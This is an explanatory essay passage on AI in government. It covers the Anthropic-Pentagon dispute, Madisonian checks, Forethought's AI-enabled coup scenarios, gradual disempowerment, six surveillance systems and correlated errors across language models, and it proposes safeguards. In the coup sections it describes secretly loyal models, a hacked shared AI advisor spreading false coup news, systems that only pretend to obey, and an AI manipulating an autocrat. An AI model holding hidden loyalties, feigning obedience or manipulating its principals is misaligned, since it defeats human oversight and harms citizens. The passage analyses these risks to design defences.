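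In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

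People often disagree about who was trying to capture what in this dispute. Some think an elected government was resisting a private company that wanted to decide how the armed forces may act. Others think the government was using its power as a customer to remove a limit that protects citizens from surveillance. Both concerns are reasonable. The Pentagon could have addressed the first by buying from another supplier, which it also did. Banning contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic did nothing to make military operations more reliable, and it showed other suppliers that they might lose business if they refused the government's terms.

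Suppose the benefits minister wants the model to treat claimants differently according to how their district voted, and the developer has trained it to refuse. He could threaten to exclude the company until it removed the safeguard. He would have a weaker legal case than the Pentagon, because the appeals court deferred to the Pentagon partly on national security grounds, but he might never have to go to court. Anthropic could afford to refuse, and it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small company that sold mainly to one government might give in without telling anyone.

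Dependence can also give the supplier power. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and CNBC reported that the Pentagon had used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. If a country's benefits agency, audit office and tribunal all relied on one model, replacing it could take longer and disrupt far more. When the contract came up for renewal, the company could use that dependence to ask for a higher price or for laws that suited it.

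## What happens to checks and balances?

An auditor, a parliament or a court ought to resist a minister who pressures a supplier, or a supplier that exploits a ministry's dependence. Whether these institutions can stop the abuse depends partly on how much of their own work they do with the same system.

### What a check needs

Montesquieu, a French judge and philosopher, argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that people with power tend to abuse it until something stops them, so "power should be a check to power". He wanted separate bodies to make the laws, carry them out and judge disputes. A body that did all three could pass a harsh law, enforce it harshly and then reject every complaint.

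In *Federalist No. 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison argued that separating the branches on paper was not enough. Each branch needed "a will of its own", so its members should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointments and pay. They also needed the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to do so. For example, a senator who wants to keep her own influence will defend the Senate's powers even if she has no interest in constitutional theory.

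A check can't work without information, which Madison didn't list as a separate requirement. The tribunal hearing the warehouse worker's appeal must be willing to rule against the agency, able to see that the agency misread her payslips, and able to make it pay. Her country could gradually lose all three without amending its constitution.

Suppose the benefits agency adopts the model first and lays off most of its caseworkers. The only explanation for a refusal is then one the model wrote, which may not match how it reached its answer. The outside checks still work at this stage, because an auditor can read the payslips herself.

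An audit office might use the country's decision-making model to choose which of a million files its staff should read. The auditor would keep her legal powers and her independence from the minister. But the model would probably pass its own mistakes, so she would rarely see them and wouldn't know what she was missing.

A parliamentary committee asks why refusals have risen. The ministry drafts its answer with the model, and the committee's staff use the same model to summarise it and suggest further questions. If members also let the model sort their letters from constituents, they may not notice that forty people have described the same mistake.

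The tribunal's judges still have the legal power to overrule the model's draft rulings, but then they have to redo the work that the draft was meant to save. Busy staff in Poland's job centres seldom did that. Overruling the model may also achieve little. If a judge orders the agency to decide 40,000 claims again without the model, the agency no longer has enough staff to do it. Parliament still has the legal power to refuse to fund the system, but using it would stop everyone's benefits.

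Personal ambition, which Madison relied on to make officials check one another, doesn't solve the problem of every office depending on the same AI system. An auditor who wants to embarrass the minister has a reason to look for mistakes, but she can only look for them with that system. She could recover much of her ability to find them by having people read a few hundred randomly chosen files, provided her office still employs people who know how to review them.

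*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies Madison's thinking to AI by treating it as a new kind of actor alongside people, states and businesses. One of its proposals would let communities refuse the deployment of an AI system in their area. That would give local people real power over a camera network, for example, but it would help less with a national benefits model, because a town can't leave the benefits system.

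### Why rulers have needed other people

A president who orders something illegal needs people to carry it out, and they can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit on power, even in established democracies.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes the two main types of coup by which people seize power now. In a military coup, officers take over by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, an existing leader removes the checks on his power one by one, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

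Both types of coup need cooperation. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers believe it has already succeeded, because they don't want to fight each other or end up on the losing side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the army is behind them, and if no one contradicts them, the claim starts to come true. A tenth of the army can be enough to seize power, but holding on to it takes wider support. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society opposed it.

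If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a ruler would need far fewer people. A ruler has to earn and keep people's loyalty, but whoever trains or instructs an AI system can try to build loyalty into it. Forethought identifies three risk factors that follow from this.

The first is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A head of state who commands the armed forces may have a respectable case that military robots should obey him, and a developer in a hurry might train them to follow both him and the law without saying which comes first. If he then gave an illegal order, the robots might carry it out, while human soldiers would notice the conflict and some would refuse.

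AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. In Forethought's account, the most likely culprit is the head of an AI company who has replaced staff with obedient AI systems. He has them build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which pass it on until it reaches military equipment. Davidson thinks it could be enough for 10% of an automated force to be secretly loyal if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

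The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. If everyone had equally good AI for strategy, hacking and weapons design, rival groups could hold each other back. But Forethought expects access to narrow as development gets more expensive, AI speeds up its own improvement and governments centralise projects for security. A few executives or officials might then have abilities that nobody else could match, and others might not even know these abilities existed.

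These factors reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to an excellent AI strategist could ask it how to get AI systems loyal to him into the army and which existing systems would support him.

One of Forethought's coup scenarios depends on people sharing an AI system and involves no robots. Officers have come to rely on AI for strategic advice, and nearly all of them use the same product because it is better than its competitors. A few plotters hack into it and make it tell every officer at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over. According to Singh, that belief is most of what a coup requires. The shared AI serves the same purpose as a captured radio station, except that each officer hears the news privately from a source he trusts.

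### What the coup argument assumes

Forethought assumes that AI can outperform top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, public administration and cyber offence, and that machines can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 it described these capabilities as far beyond those of existing systems but plausible within five to ten years. It estimated that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI worker if each copy were about as efficient as a human brain.

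The argument applies even in a democracy with several AI developers, though a single developer would make a coup much more likely. It also applies if AI doesn't reliably do what people want, because a plotter might seize power with systems that only pretended to obey, and later lose that power to them.

The argument about seizing power is more convincing than the one about keeping it. A few automated battalions might be enough to take a capital. But a ruler who has dismissed his officials still needs people to run power stations, repair data centres and grow food until machines can do that work too. Until then, a general strike could hurt him. Forethought argues that AI workers would eventually make strikes ineffective, but that would require robots as well as software.

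Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends this but doubts it would be enough. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim that the law supports them, and an AI system would have to decide which claim to accept. A government could also press the developer to remove the safeguard, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic over Claude's restrictions.

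*From Democracies to Autocracies* objects to treating authoritarian uses of AI as a danger that depends on future models, and cites Forethought's report as one example of this. It argues that ordinary systems already do harm when officials use them badly.

Forethought's own report supports this with a more modest claim, that governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they are short of staff, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers selectively. Suppose a president wants tax audits of 2,000 people who gave money to the opposition. At 40 hours each, the audits would occupy 50 inspectors for a year, and some of them would notice that the people being audited were all opposition donors. With a capable AI system, one official could start all 2,000 audits in an afternoon. A court that reviewed each audit separately might find them all lawful.

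### When the state no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over government without anyone planning a coup. Elections are the visible way citizens keep a state on their side, but the state's need for citizens may matter even more. They pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its police and army, so even a selfish government has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of this work, those reasons would weaken.

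States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. They depend less on taxing their citizens, and they can use the oil money to keep the army and powerful families loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar where governments live mainly on taxes from AI companies. Norway, by contrast, stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil.

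Kulveit and colleagues accept that a highly automated state might look excellent, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Politicians would still officially be in charge, but they would increasingly ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Oversight boards would survive, though they might need more AI to understand what they were overseeing. In the warehouse worker's country, the politicians and the oversight boards would all rely on the same model.

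In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that every feedback loop in this account makes further loss of influence more likely. He thinks the account leaves out people who notice what is happening, organise against it and sometimes win. Technologies have always met resistance, and he expects countries to take AI in different directions, so some trends may even reverse.

Jedlička is right that people react, but resistance requires leverage, and much of that leverage comes from being needed. A strike by tax inspectors matters only while the government depends on them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will push back while the state still relies on their work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will, because companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

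The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as a narrow corridor between a state strong enough to crush society and one too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. In their account, a country stays in the corridor only if its state and society grow stronger together. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) build on this idea in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They argue that AI that matches skilled adults across a wide range of mental work could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

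A government that used AI to monitor citizens in detail could become despotic. But if companies, gangs and private groups had better AI than the government, it might be unable to enforce its own laws. A benefits agency with poor tools, for example, could be unable to stop well-equipped fraudsters. This complicates the case against centralisation, and it means that limits on government AI need to leave the state able to do its job. Bullock and colleagues want institutions that combine AI with human oversight, but the right balance will differ between countries and change with the technology.

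### Can a good decision be illegitimate?

Danaher's worry could arise even in a country where AI is accurate and nobody abuses it. Governments force people to do things, and he asks what makes their way of deciding legitimate. Some philosophers judge it by its results, and others by its procedure, such as whether the people affected can understand it and have a say. Danaher thinks both count, because good results don't excuse cruelty to a witness any more than a respectful procedure excuses a disastrous decision.

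He argues that legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting how far they can do either. He adapts this argument from the philosopher David Estlund, who argued that rule by the wisest could be illegitimate even if they decided better than everyone else, because other people would have to obey decisions whose reasons they couldn't examine.

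Danaher describes an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm stores each item wherever there is space, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. Workers understand that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. He fears that officials could come to depend on algorithms for public decisions in the same way, through steps that each looked sensible at the time.

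Danaher says people subject to force must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind it, though they don't need every technical detail. He therefore rejects the reply that citizens need to know only a system's general purpose, such as catching tax evaders. The explanation he requires is hard to provide, because companies and governments keep algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that no human wrote, and new programs build on layers of old ones. If only the programmers understand the system, citizens are living under an elite, which was Estlund's original worry.

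Danaher sees a trade-off when governments use algorithms to make decisions. The decisions may become more accurate and fair, but people may understand them less and participate less in making them. He doesn't conclude that governments should reject algorithms, which could find tax evasion that overstretched inspectors miss and, if designed carefully, might be less biased than officials.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity isn't wrong in itself. It makes human government illegitimate because officials who hide their reasons go on to violate the public's rights and their own duties. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties, so Volkov thinks critics need a different argument against rule by algorithm.

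This reply works best for a system that governs without human officials, and no country has one. If officials stay responsible for what they do through AI, as Albania's Constitutional Court held, the official who refuses the warehouse worker's claim still owes her an explanation, which is harder to give if he can't explain the model. She also needs the explanation to challenge the refusal, because she can't tell the tribunal that the agency misread her payslips if all she knows is that the model weighed her whole file.

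### Six systems under six governments

Much of this is theory or forecast. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez examine six systems that authorities have developed or used. They chose systems with credible evidence of AI, a role in surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and enough public documentation in English, and they sought a range of political regimes. They followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current state, using sources that included audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism.

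| System | Where | Purpose | What the comparison reports about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines data on residents and identifies people as security threats | Little public information about safeguards |
| Sfera | Moscow | Recognises faces in the metro | A 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement from its limits |
| Lavender | Gaza, used by the Israeli military | Recommends people as targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each, though the military says they check targets against the law |
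| Live facial recognition vans | Britain | Look for suspects in public places | Police operators have wide discretion |
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read vehicle licence plates | Police must record why they search, but often do so vaguely |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looks for fraud in welfare applications | The city tested it for bias and closed it |

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the features that help authoritarian rule did not differ clearly between democracies and autocracies. In both, officials connected previously separate databases, used administrative records for police work and treated human review as a formality. Moscow introduced Sfera as an easier way to pay for the metro, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

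The systems didn't need advanced AI either. The cameras in Xinjiang use sophisticated image recognition, but investigators say the police detain people based on simple rules. A government that wanted to abuse a benefits model could do so without a more advanced one.

The Xinjiang and Moscow systems were the most centralised, and few institutions had the power to block them. Flock's camera network was the least centralised, but it was also hard to control. Police, businesses and residents' associations all use it, so it is often unclear who should answer for a bad search. Some federal agencies have got around state laws on licence plate data through informal arrangements with local users. Splitting a system among many users therefore doesn't create checks by itself, because someone still needs the duty and the power to stop misuse.

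The comparison covers only six cases, which is too few to support general conclusions, and the cases differ greatly in scale and purpose. The authors selected tools of surveillance and control, so their results can't show how often government AI leads to abuse. They also looked for features that help authoritarian rule and left those that hinder it for later work, so the study doesn't measure how much difference a free press or an independent court makes. None of the six cases involves a ministry, its auditor and the courts all depending on one model.

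Of the six systems, SlimmeCheck is the closest to the warehouse worker's case and the only one that the authorities are known to have formally shut down. In tests, it wrongly flagged people more often if they weren't Dutch citizens. City officials ended the project after an evaluation showed it did worse than the existing process. According to some unconfirmed reports, the Israeli military has stopped using Lavender. The other four systems are expanding.

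### Could AI strengthen the checks instead?

An audit office with enough staff to read 1,000 of its million files a year could use a model to read them all. A member of parliament with two assistants could use one to compare a minister's answer with ten years of earlier answers overnight. This would give both institutions much more information, which they have always had less of than the government. Bullock and colleagues also think AI could improve the connection between voters and their representatives, who can't now follow what each constituent wants.

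Better information helps only if somebody acts on it. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so. Robodebt's officials likewise ignored the tribunal's rulings.

Schneier on Security's *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025) predicts that governments and politicians will first use AI where the public has the least oversight. More promising uses, such as an AI proxy that helps a citizen vote on many complicated ballot measures, will probably come later because people have good reasons to distrust them. If so, ministries could use AI for years before the institutions that check them catch up.

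Defenders of AI can fairly point out that humans concentrate power very well without it. The executive coups Davidson cites, in Venezuela and Hungary, happened through ordinary politics. The Dutch Council of State's harsh rulings on childcare benefits didn't depend on a computer either. A single model with complete records might be easier to investigate than a group of loyalists who settle things by phone.

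But those leaders needed many helpers, and helpers can change sides. Opponents of an elected strongman can win over judges, officials and members of his own party, but not a model that he controls. The comparison with human government would be reassuring if AI only gave rulers better advice, but it becomes much less so as AI replaces the people who might refuse orders.

### Could a centralised autocracy fool itself?

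Some scholars think that AI could weaken dictators. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay, that autocrats who rely on AI may lose touch with their own countries. According to a passage quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, AI can reinforce autocratic regimes' "own ideologies and fantasies".

People who fear the police don't say what they think, so a system that learns from their messages and behaviour may report that they are content. The ruler concludes that his policies are popular and continues them. If he punishes the few who complain, everyone else becomes more careful, and the data gets worse. Democracies have biased systems too, but people there can protest, sue or vote when an algorithm treats them unfairly, so leaders are more likely to hear about it. Farrell and colleagues think much of the bias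 in an autocracy stays hidden from its leaders.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* describes a similar trap without AI. In its mathematical model, a dictator who represses opponents is safer for now but has more to lose if he falls. He therefore prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones, and the loyal ones make worse decisions. He ends up in a bubble even though each step is rational.

AI might free a ruler from having to choose between loyal advisers and competent ones, because a system could be both. This is the main reason to doubt that self-deception will bring down AI-run autocracies. But even a brilliant AI adviser would still rely on the answers of frightened people. It might correct for their fear if it could check those answers against a reliable source, such as shop sales or anonymous surveys, and if the ruler was willing to hear the result.

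In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes another danger for dictators. The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what reached him. For a time, Sejanus held much of the real power. Harari thinks an AI system could gain the same hold over a modern autocrat. He thinks this would be easier than gaining it over a democracy, because the system would have to manipulate only one person.

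Farrell and colleagues' argument is a reason for an autocrat not to centralise his decisions in AI, but it doesn't help his subjects stop him. A deluded regime can last a long time, and it is mainly other people who suffer from its mistakes. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions, but the Communist Party remained in power.

### What makes it hard to go back

Amsterdam could drop SlimmeCheck easily because it still had its old process and had measured how well that worked. After ten years with one national model, a benefits agency would probably have no old process to return to. It might not be able to show that its staff had made better decisions than the model, since nobody would have decided a claim by hand for years.

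Skills can disappear before machines can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that when people expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in learning it, which makes automation more necessary. They are writing about the economy, but a graduate choosing a career would have the same reason not to train as a caseworker.

How fast an office can recover depends heavily on how many experienced people remain. Suppose the agency needs 1,000 caseworkers to decide its million claims by hand, and each experienced one can train three recruits a year. If it has kept 100, it will have 400 after one year and 1,600 after two. If it has kept only ten, it will need four years. This assumes that nobody leaves and that enough people apply. With no experienced staff, the agency would first have to find someone who remembered how the work was done.

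One government decision could close a national model, whereas thousands of separate customers would have to give up Flock's cameras. But the order to close it has to come from someone in power, who may be the person the model serves. A hidden objective or a captured system could therefore last much longer than an honest mistake, which ministers have no reason to protect.

Dictators have always had to worry about their allies, and they eventually die. In the extreme case Forethought describes, a ruler with a fully automated state could replace even the supporters who helped him seize power, and leave AI systems to pursue his goals after his death. That would require machines that could maintain themselves and the economy without human help, so it is much further away than the loss of a few thousand caseworkers.

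For a democracy, the nearer danger is that a change of government will change very little. Voters can remove the minister who chose the model, but his successor inherits the same model, the same contract and hardly any caseworkers. Unless she can keep the benefits going without the model, she will probably leave it running.

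## Would several systems be safer than one?

A new minister who inherits the country's only benefits model can't easily switch it off. If three companies' models were already deciding claims together, she could drop one and the payments would continue. Whether three models would also make fewer mistakes than one depends on how often they are wrong about the same claim.

### Three systems and a vote

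Suppose three systems each decide every claim, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority wins. If they err independently, the chance that two or all three of them are wrong is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that in half of all cases the three systems share the same outcome, so that all are right or all are wrong, and in the other half they are independent:

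0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.064

The majority is now wrong in 6.4% of cases. Adding two more systems makes little difference:

| Cases in which all systems share an outcome | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Half | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If the systems share half of their outcomes, adding more systems cannot bring the error rate below 5%, because the shared cases alone produce that many errors.

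A majority vote among several systems can also be wrong more often than the best of them. If one system is wrong 5% of the time and the other two are wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 5.6% of the time, even if their errors are independent. The government would do better using the best system alone, provided it knew which one that was.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers were combining separately written programs long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program for the same job, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The method is only as reliable as promised if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

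Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

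Knight and Leveson had told the students not to discuss the work, and the shared failures involved programs from both universities. Some of these failures came from the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which may be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second possibility. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs.

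Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents running models from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 test cases. On a million further cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle that holds three points. They used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

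Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. The biggest gain came from outvoting one very bad program. It failed 10,469 times on its own, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. But if two programs in a group made the same mistake about circles, the group's answer was wrong too. Similarly, a vote among three models would protect the warehouse worker from one badly flawed model, but not from a misreading of payslips that two of them shared.

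### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. If the trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but be worse at catching one another's.

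Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the number of models, k, and the average correlation between their errors, r:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine misjudged 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The panel judged 72.0% of the pairs correctly, and the best single model judged 71.8% correctly. Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. But by the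 same measure, the human annotators were more independent than the models.

Estimates based on how often pairs of models fail together can also understate how often all the models fail at once. When they do, no vote among their answers can produce the right one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% expected from their pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared failure.

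Using different models still has some value. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of model mattered much more than the wording of the prompt, so three offices that use one model with different instructions should expect little protection.

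It is less clear whether the models need to come from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models, but errors were not clearly more similar among models of the same family. Chen found slightly higher correlations within a provider than between providers. So for ordinary errors, a second model from the same company may be nearly as useful as one from a competitor.

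Even partly independent systems can greatly reduce the number of people whom every office refuses. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the best-ranked quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That share would have been 75% if all the firms had used one model with one ranking, and about 0.3% if each firm had ranked applicants at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

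### Why models go wrong together

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists things that two AI systems may share and that could lead them to make similar mistakes, including training text, a base model, later training methods, software tools and instructions. A system from a different supplier probably had different later training, but it probably learned from much of the same public text. Companies also train models on text written by other models, which can pass on both mistakes and preferences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests several of these causes for similar forecasting errors in three companies' models, but could not separate their effects.

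Several systems can also make the same mistake if they are built to the same faulty requirements. If three suppliers had each built a system for Robodebt, all three would have averaged incomes as the government asked, so their agreement would not have been evidence that averaging was lawful.

Hard cases can make systems fail together even if they have nothing in common. Suppose 10% of claimants have gaps in their work records. The agency's model wrongly decides 5% of ordinary claims and 55% of claims with gaps, or 10% overall. Each auditor in this table would miss an error in 10% of files on average:

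| Auditor | Misses errors in ordinary files | Misses errors in files with gaps | All claims in which an error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused by gaps, like the agency's model | 5% | 55% | 3.25% |
| Equally good with both | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Checks tax records that explain the gaps | 11% | 0% | 0.5% |

Ghanem gives the general rule, which comes from earlier work on software reliability:

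errors that get through = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the agency and the auditor are weak on the same files. An auditor with different evidence can be strongest where the agency is weakest, which makes the covariance negative and lets the pair do better than if their errors were independent. Access to tax records, or a phone call to the warehouse, may therefore help more than a third language model.

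A government could estimate how often its candidate models fail together by testing them on old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. This needn't be expensive, since Chen's reported experiments cost about $270 in total. Rare joint failures are harder to measure. To be 95% sure that two models fail together on fewer than one claim in a million, the government would need to test them on about 3 million claims and find no joint failures. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* raises the same problem for software on which lives depend.

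### Disagreement as an alarm

When systems disagree, they can trigger a fallback instead of voting. Knight and Leveson mention railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, that relied on two programs and turned red if the programs gave different results. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, because the crew had backup procedures for landing without it.

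A benefits agency could likewise send every disagreement to a caseworker. With two independent systems that are each wrong 10% of the time, caseworkers would read 180,000 of a million claims and miss 10,000 errors where both systems made the same mistake. If the systems always gave the same answer on half of the claims and were independent on the rest, caseworkers would read only 90,000 claims but miss 55,000 errors. Managers who saw fewer disagreements might think the systems had improved.

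### Why a secret loyalty is easier to outvote

Ordinary errors come largely from things suppliers share, such as public text and hard cases, but an attacker who wants several models to favour one road builder usually has to compromise each model separately. Suppose each of three models has a 5% chance of favouring the builder, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of them do is only about 0.7%.

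One disloyal model could still tip a close vote. In the earlier tender example, the model gave the firm 120 of 160 near-ties, when a fair model would have given it 80. If two honest models joined it and each independently picked the firm in a random half of the near-ties, the majority would give the firm 100, halving its gain from 40 extra contracts to 20. If the two honest models always agreed with each other, the disloyal one could never change the result and the firm would gain nothing. Similarity between honest models therefore helps them outvote a disloyal one, even though it stops them from catching each other's mistakes. An auditor could also investigate the differences between the models, as Banerjee suggests.

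An accidental preference is harder to outvote because all the systems may share it. Three models trained on the same 20 years of contract awards might all favour the firm that once owned the only asphalt plant.

Several models also offer little protection if one person controls them all. A minister who can edit three system prompts can add the same instruction about opposition districts to each. A shared gateway creates the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) reached all 15 of the models they tested through OpenRouter, which is convenient for research. If a government relied on one gateway, whoever ran it could add an instruction to every request, or secretly send all the requests to one model. The offices would see three matching answers and wrongly take them as independent confirmation. To detect such tampering, an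 office could send a random sample of claims directly to each supplier and compare the answers with those that came through the gateway.

### Safeguards against capture

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. It also recommends that no one person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The second rule matters because buying drones from five companies gives little protection if one general commands all the drones. Forethought also wants AI developers to share their most capable systems with several independent bodies, so that no small group has exclusive access. In the warehouse worker's country, the tribunal could choose its own model, write its own instructions and control the budget for both.

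Forethought would avoid a single national AI project unless it were needed to reduce other risks. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but thinks some, such as limits that a developer builds into its product, would be harder for one person to remove. *The Digital Gorilla* also argues for dividing authority over AI, but acknowledges that its proposals assume a liberal democracy whose institutions can already share power.

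Another approach is to build AI that puts the law ahead of its user. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in government should serve their principals only within the law and refuse illegal orders. The laws they have in mind include core constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent might refuse the minister's instruction to treat opposition districts differently. It would be less useful for preventing 2,000 tax audits of opposition donors if each audit looked lawful by itself.

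The agent would also need to know the law. When Manrique and colleagues tested models on Colombian law, the best one answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. But no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers, and only about half of the legal rules they cited were right. The models had no access to statutes or the internet, so a system that could look up the law would probably do better. Even a perfectly informed system, though, might have followed the Dutch Council of State and demanded whole years of childcare benefit back from parents. It would be safer to have AI refuse clear violations and refer disputed points to a court.

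Publishing the system prompt would expose a minister who changed it for his own ends. The agency could label each version with a number, a date and the name of the person who approved it, and state in every refusal letter which version it had used. A lawyer could then see if refusals in opposition districts rose the week after a change. Publishing the prompt wouldn't reveal an objective hidden in the model's weights, and publishing every detail would help fraudsters and bidders tailor their applications. The agency could immediately publish the eligibility rules and give the full prompt to the tribunal and the audit office.

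An expiry date would make a government justify the system again. Parliament might let the agency use a model for three years, after which the permission would end unless members voted to renew it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* counts the ability to change goals, as well as to set them, among the conditions of being in control. An expiry date provides that ability only if the agency could manage without the model, and a minister with a loyal majority could renew the permission anyway.

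### Safeguards against repeated errors

An appeal to a human judge can correct a mistake that every model makes, provided the judge has the power to reverse the decision and order payment. Ghanem observes that someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming her own view is no longer independent of it. The judge in the warehouse worker's case should therefore read the payslips before she sees the model's draft.

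Appeals help only the people who make them. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses payments to 10,000 people. If one in ten appeals and the tribunal corrects 80% of those cases, 9,200 people still go without their money. One successful appeal could help many more of them if the law required the agency to search for similar files and decide them again. Without that duty, the agency could accept each ruling and keep making the same mistake for everyone else, as Robodebt's officials did.

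To keep its manual skills, the agency could have caseworkers decide a random 10% of claims without seeing the model's answer. If the agency receives a million claims a year and each caseworker can decide 1,000, this would take 100 caseworkers. They would stay in practice and could train others if the agency had to stop using the model. The agency could also run the model on the same claims and investigate where its answers differ from the caseworkers' decisions, which would help find errors that other AI systems share. The government would have to pay the 100 salaries, and claimants in the sample would probably wait longer.

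### What several systems cost

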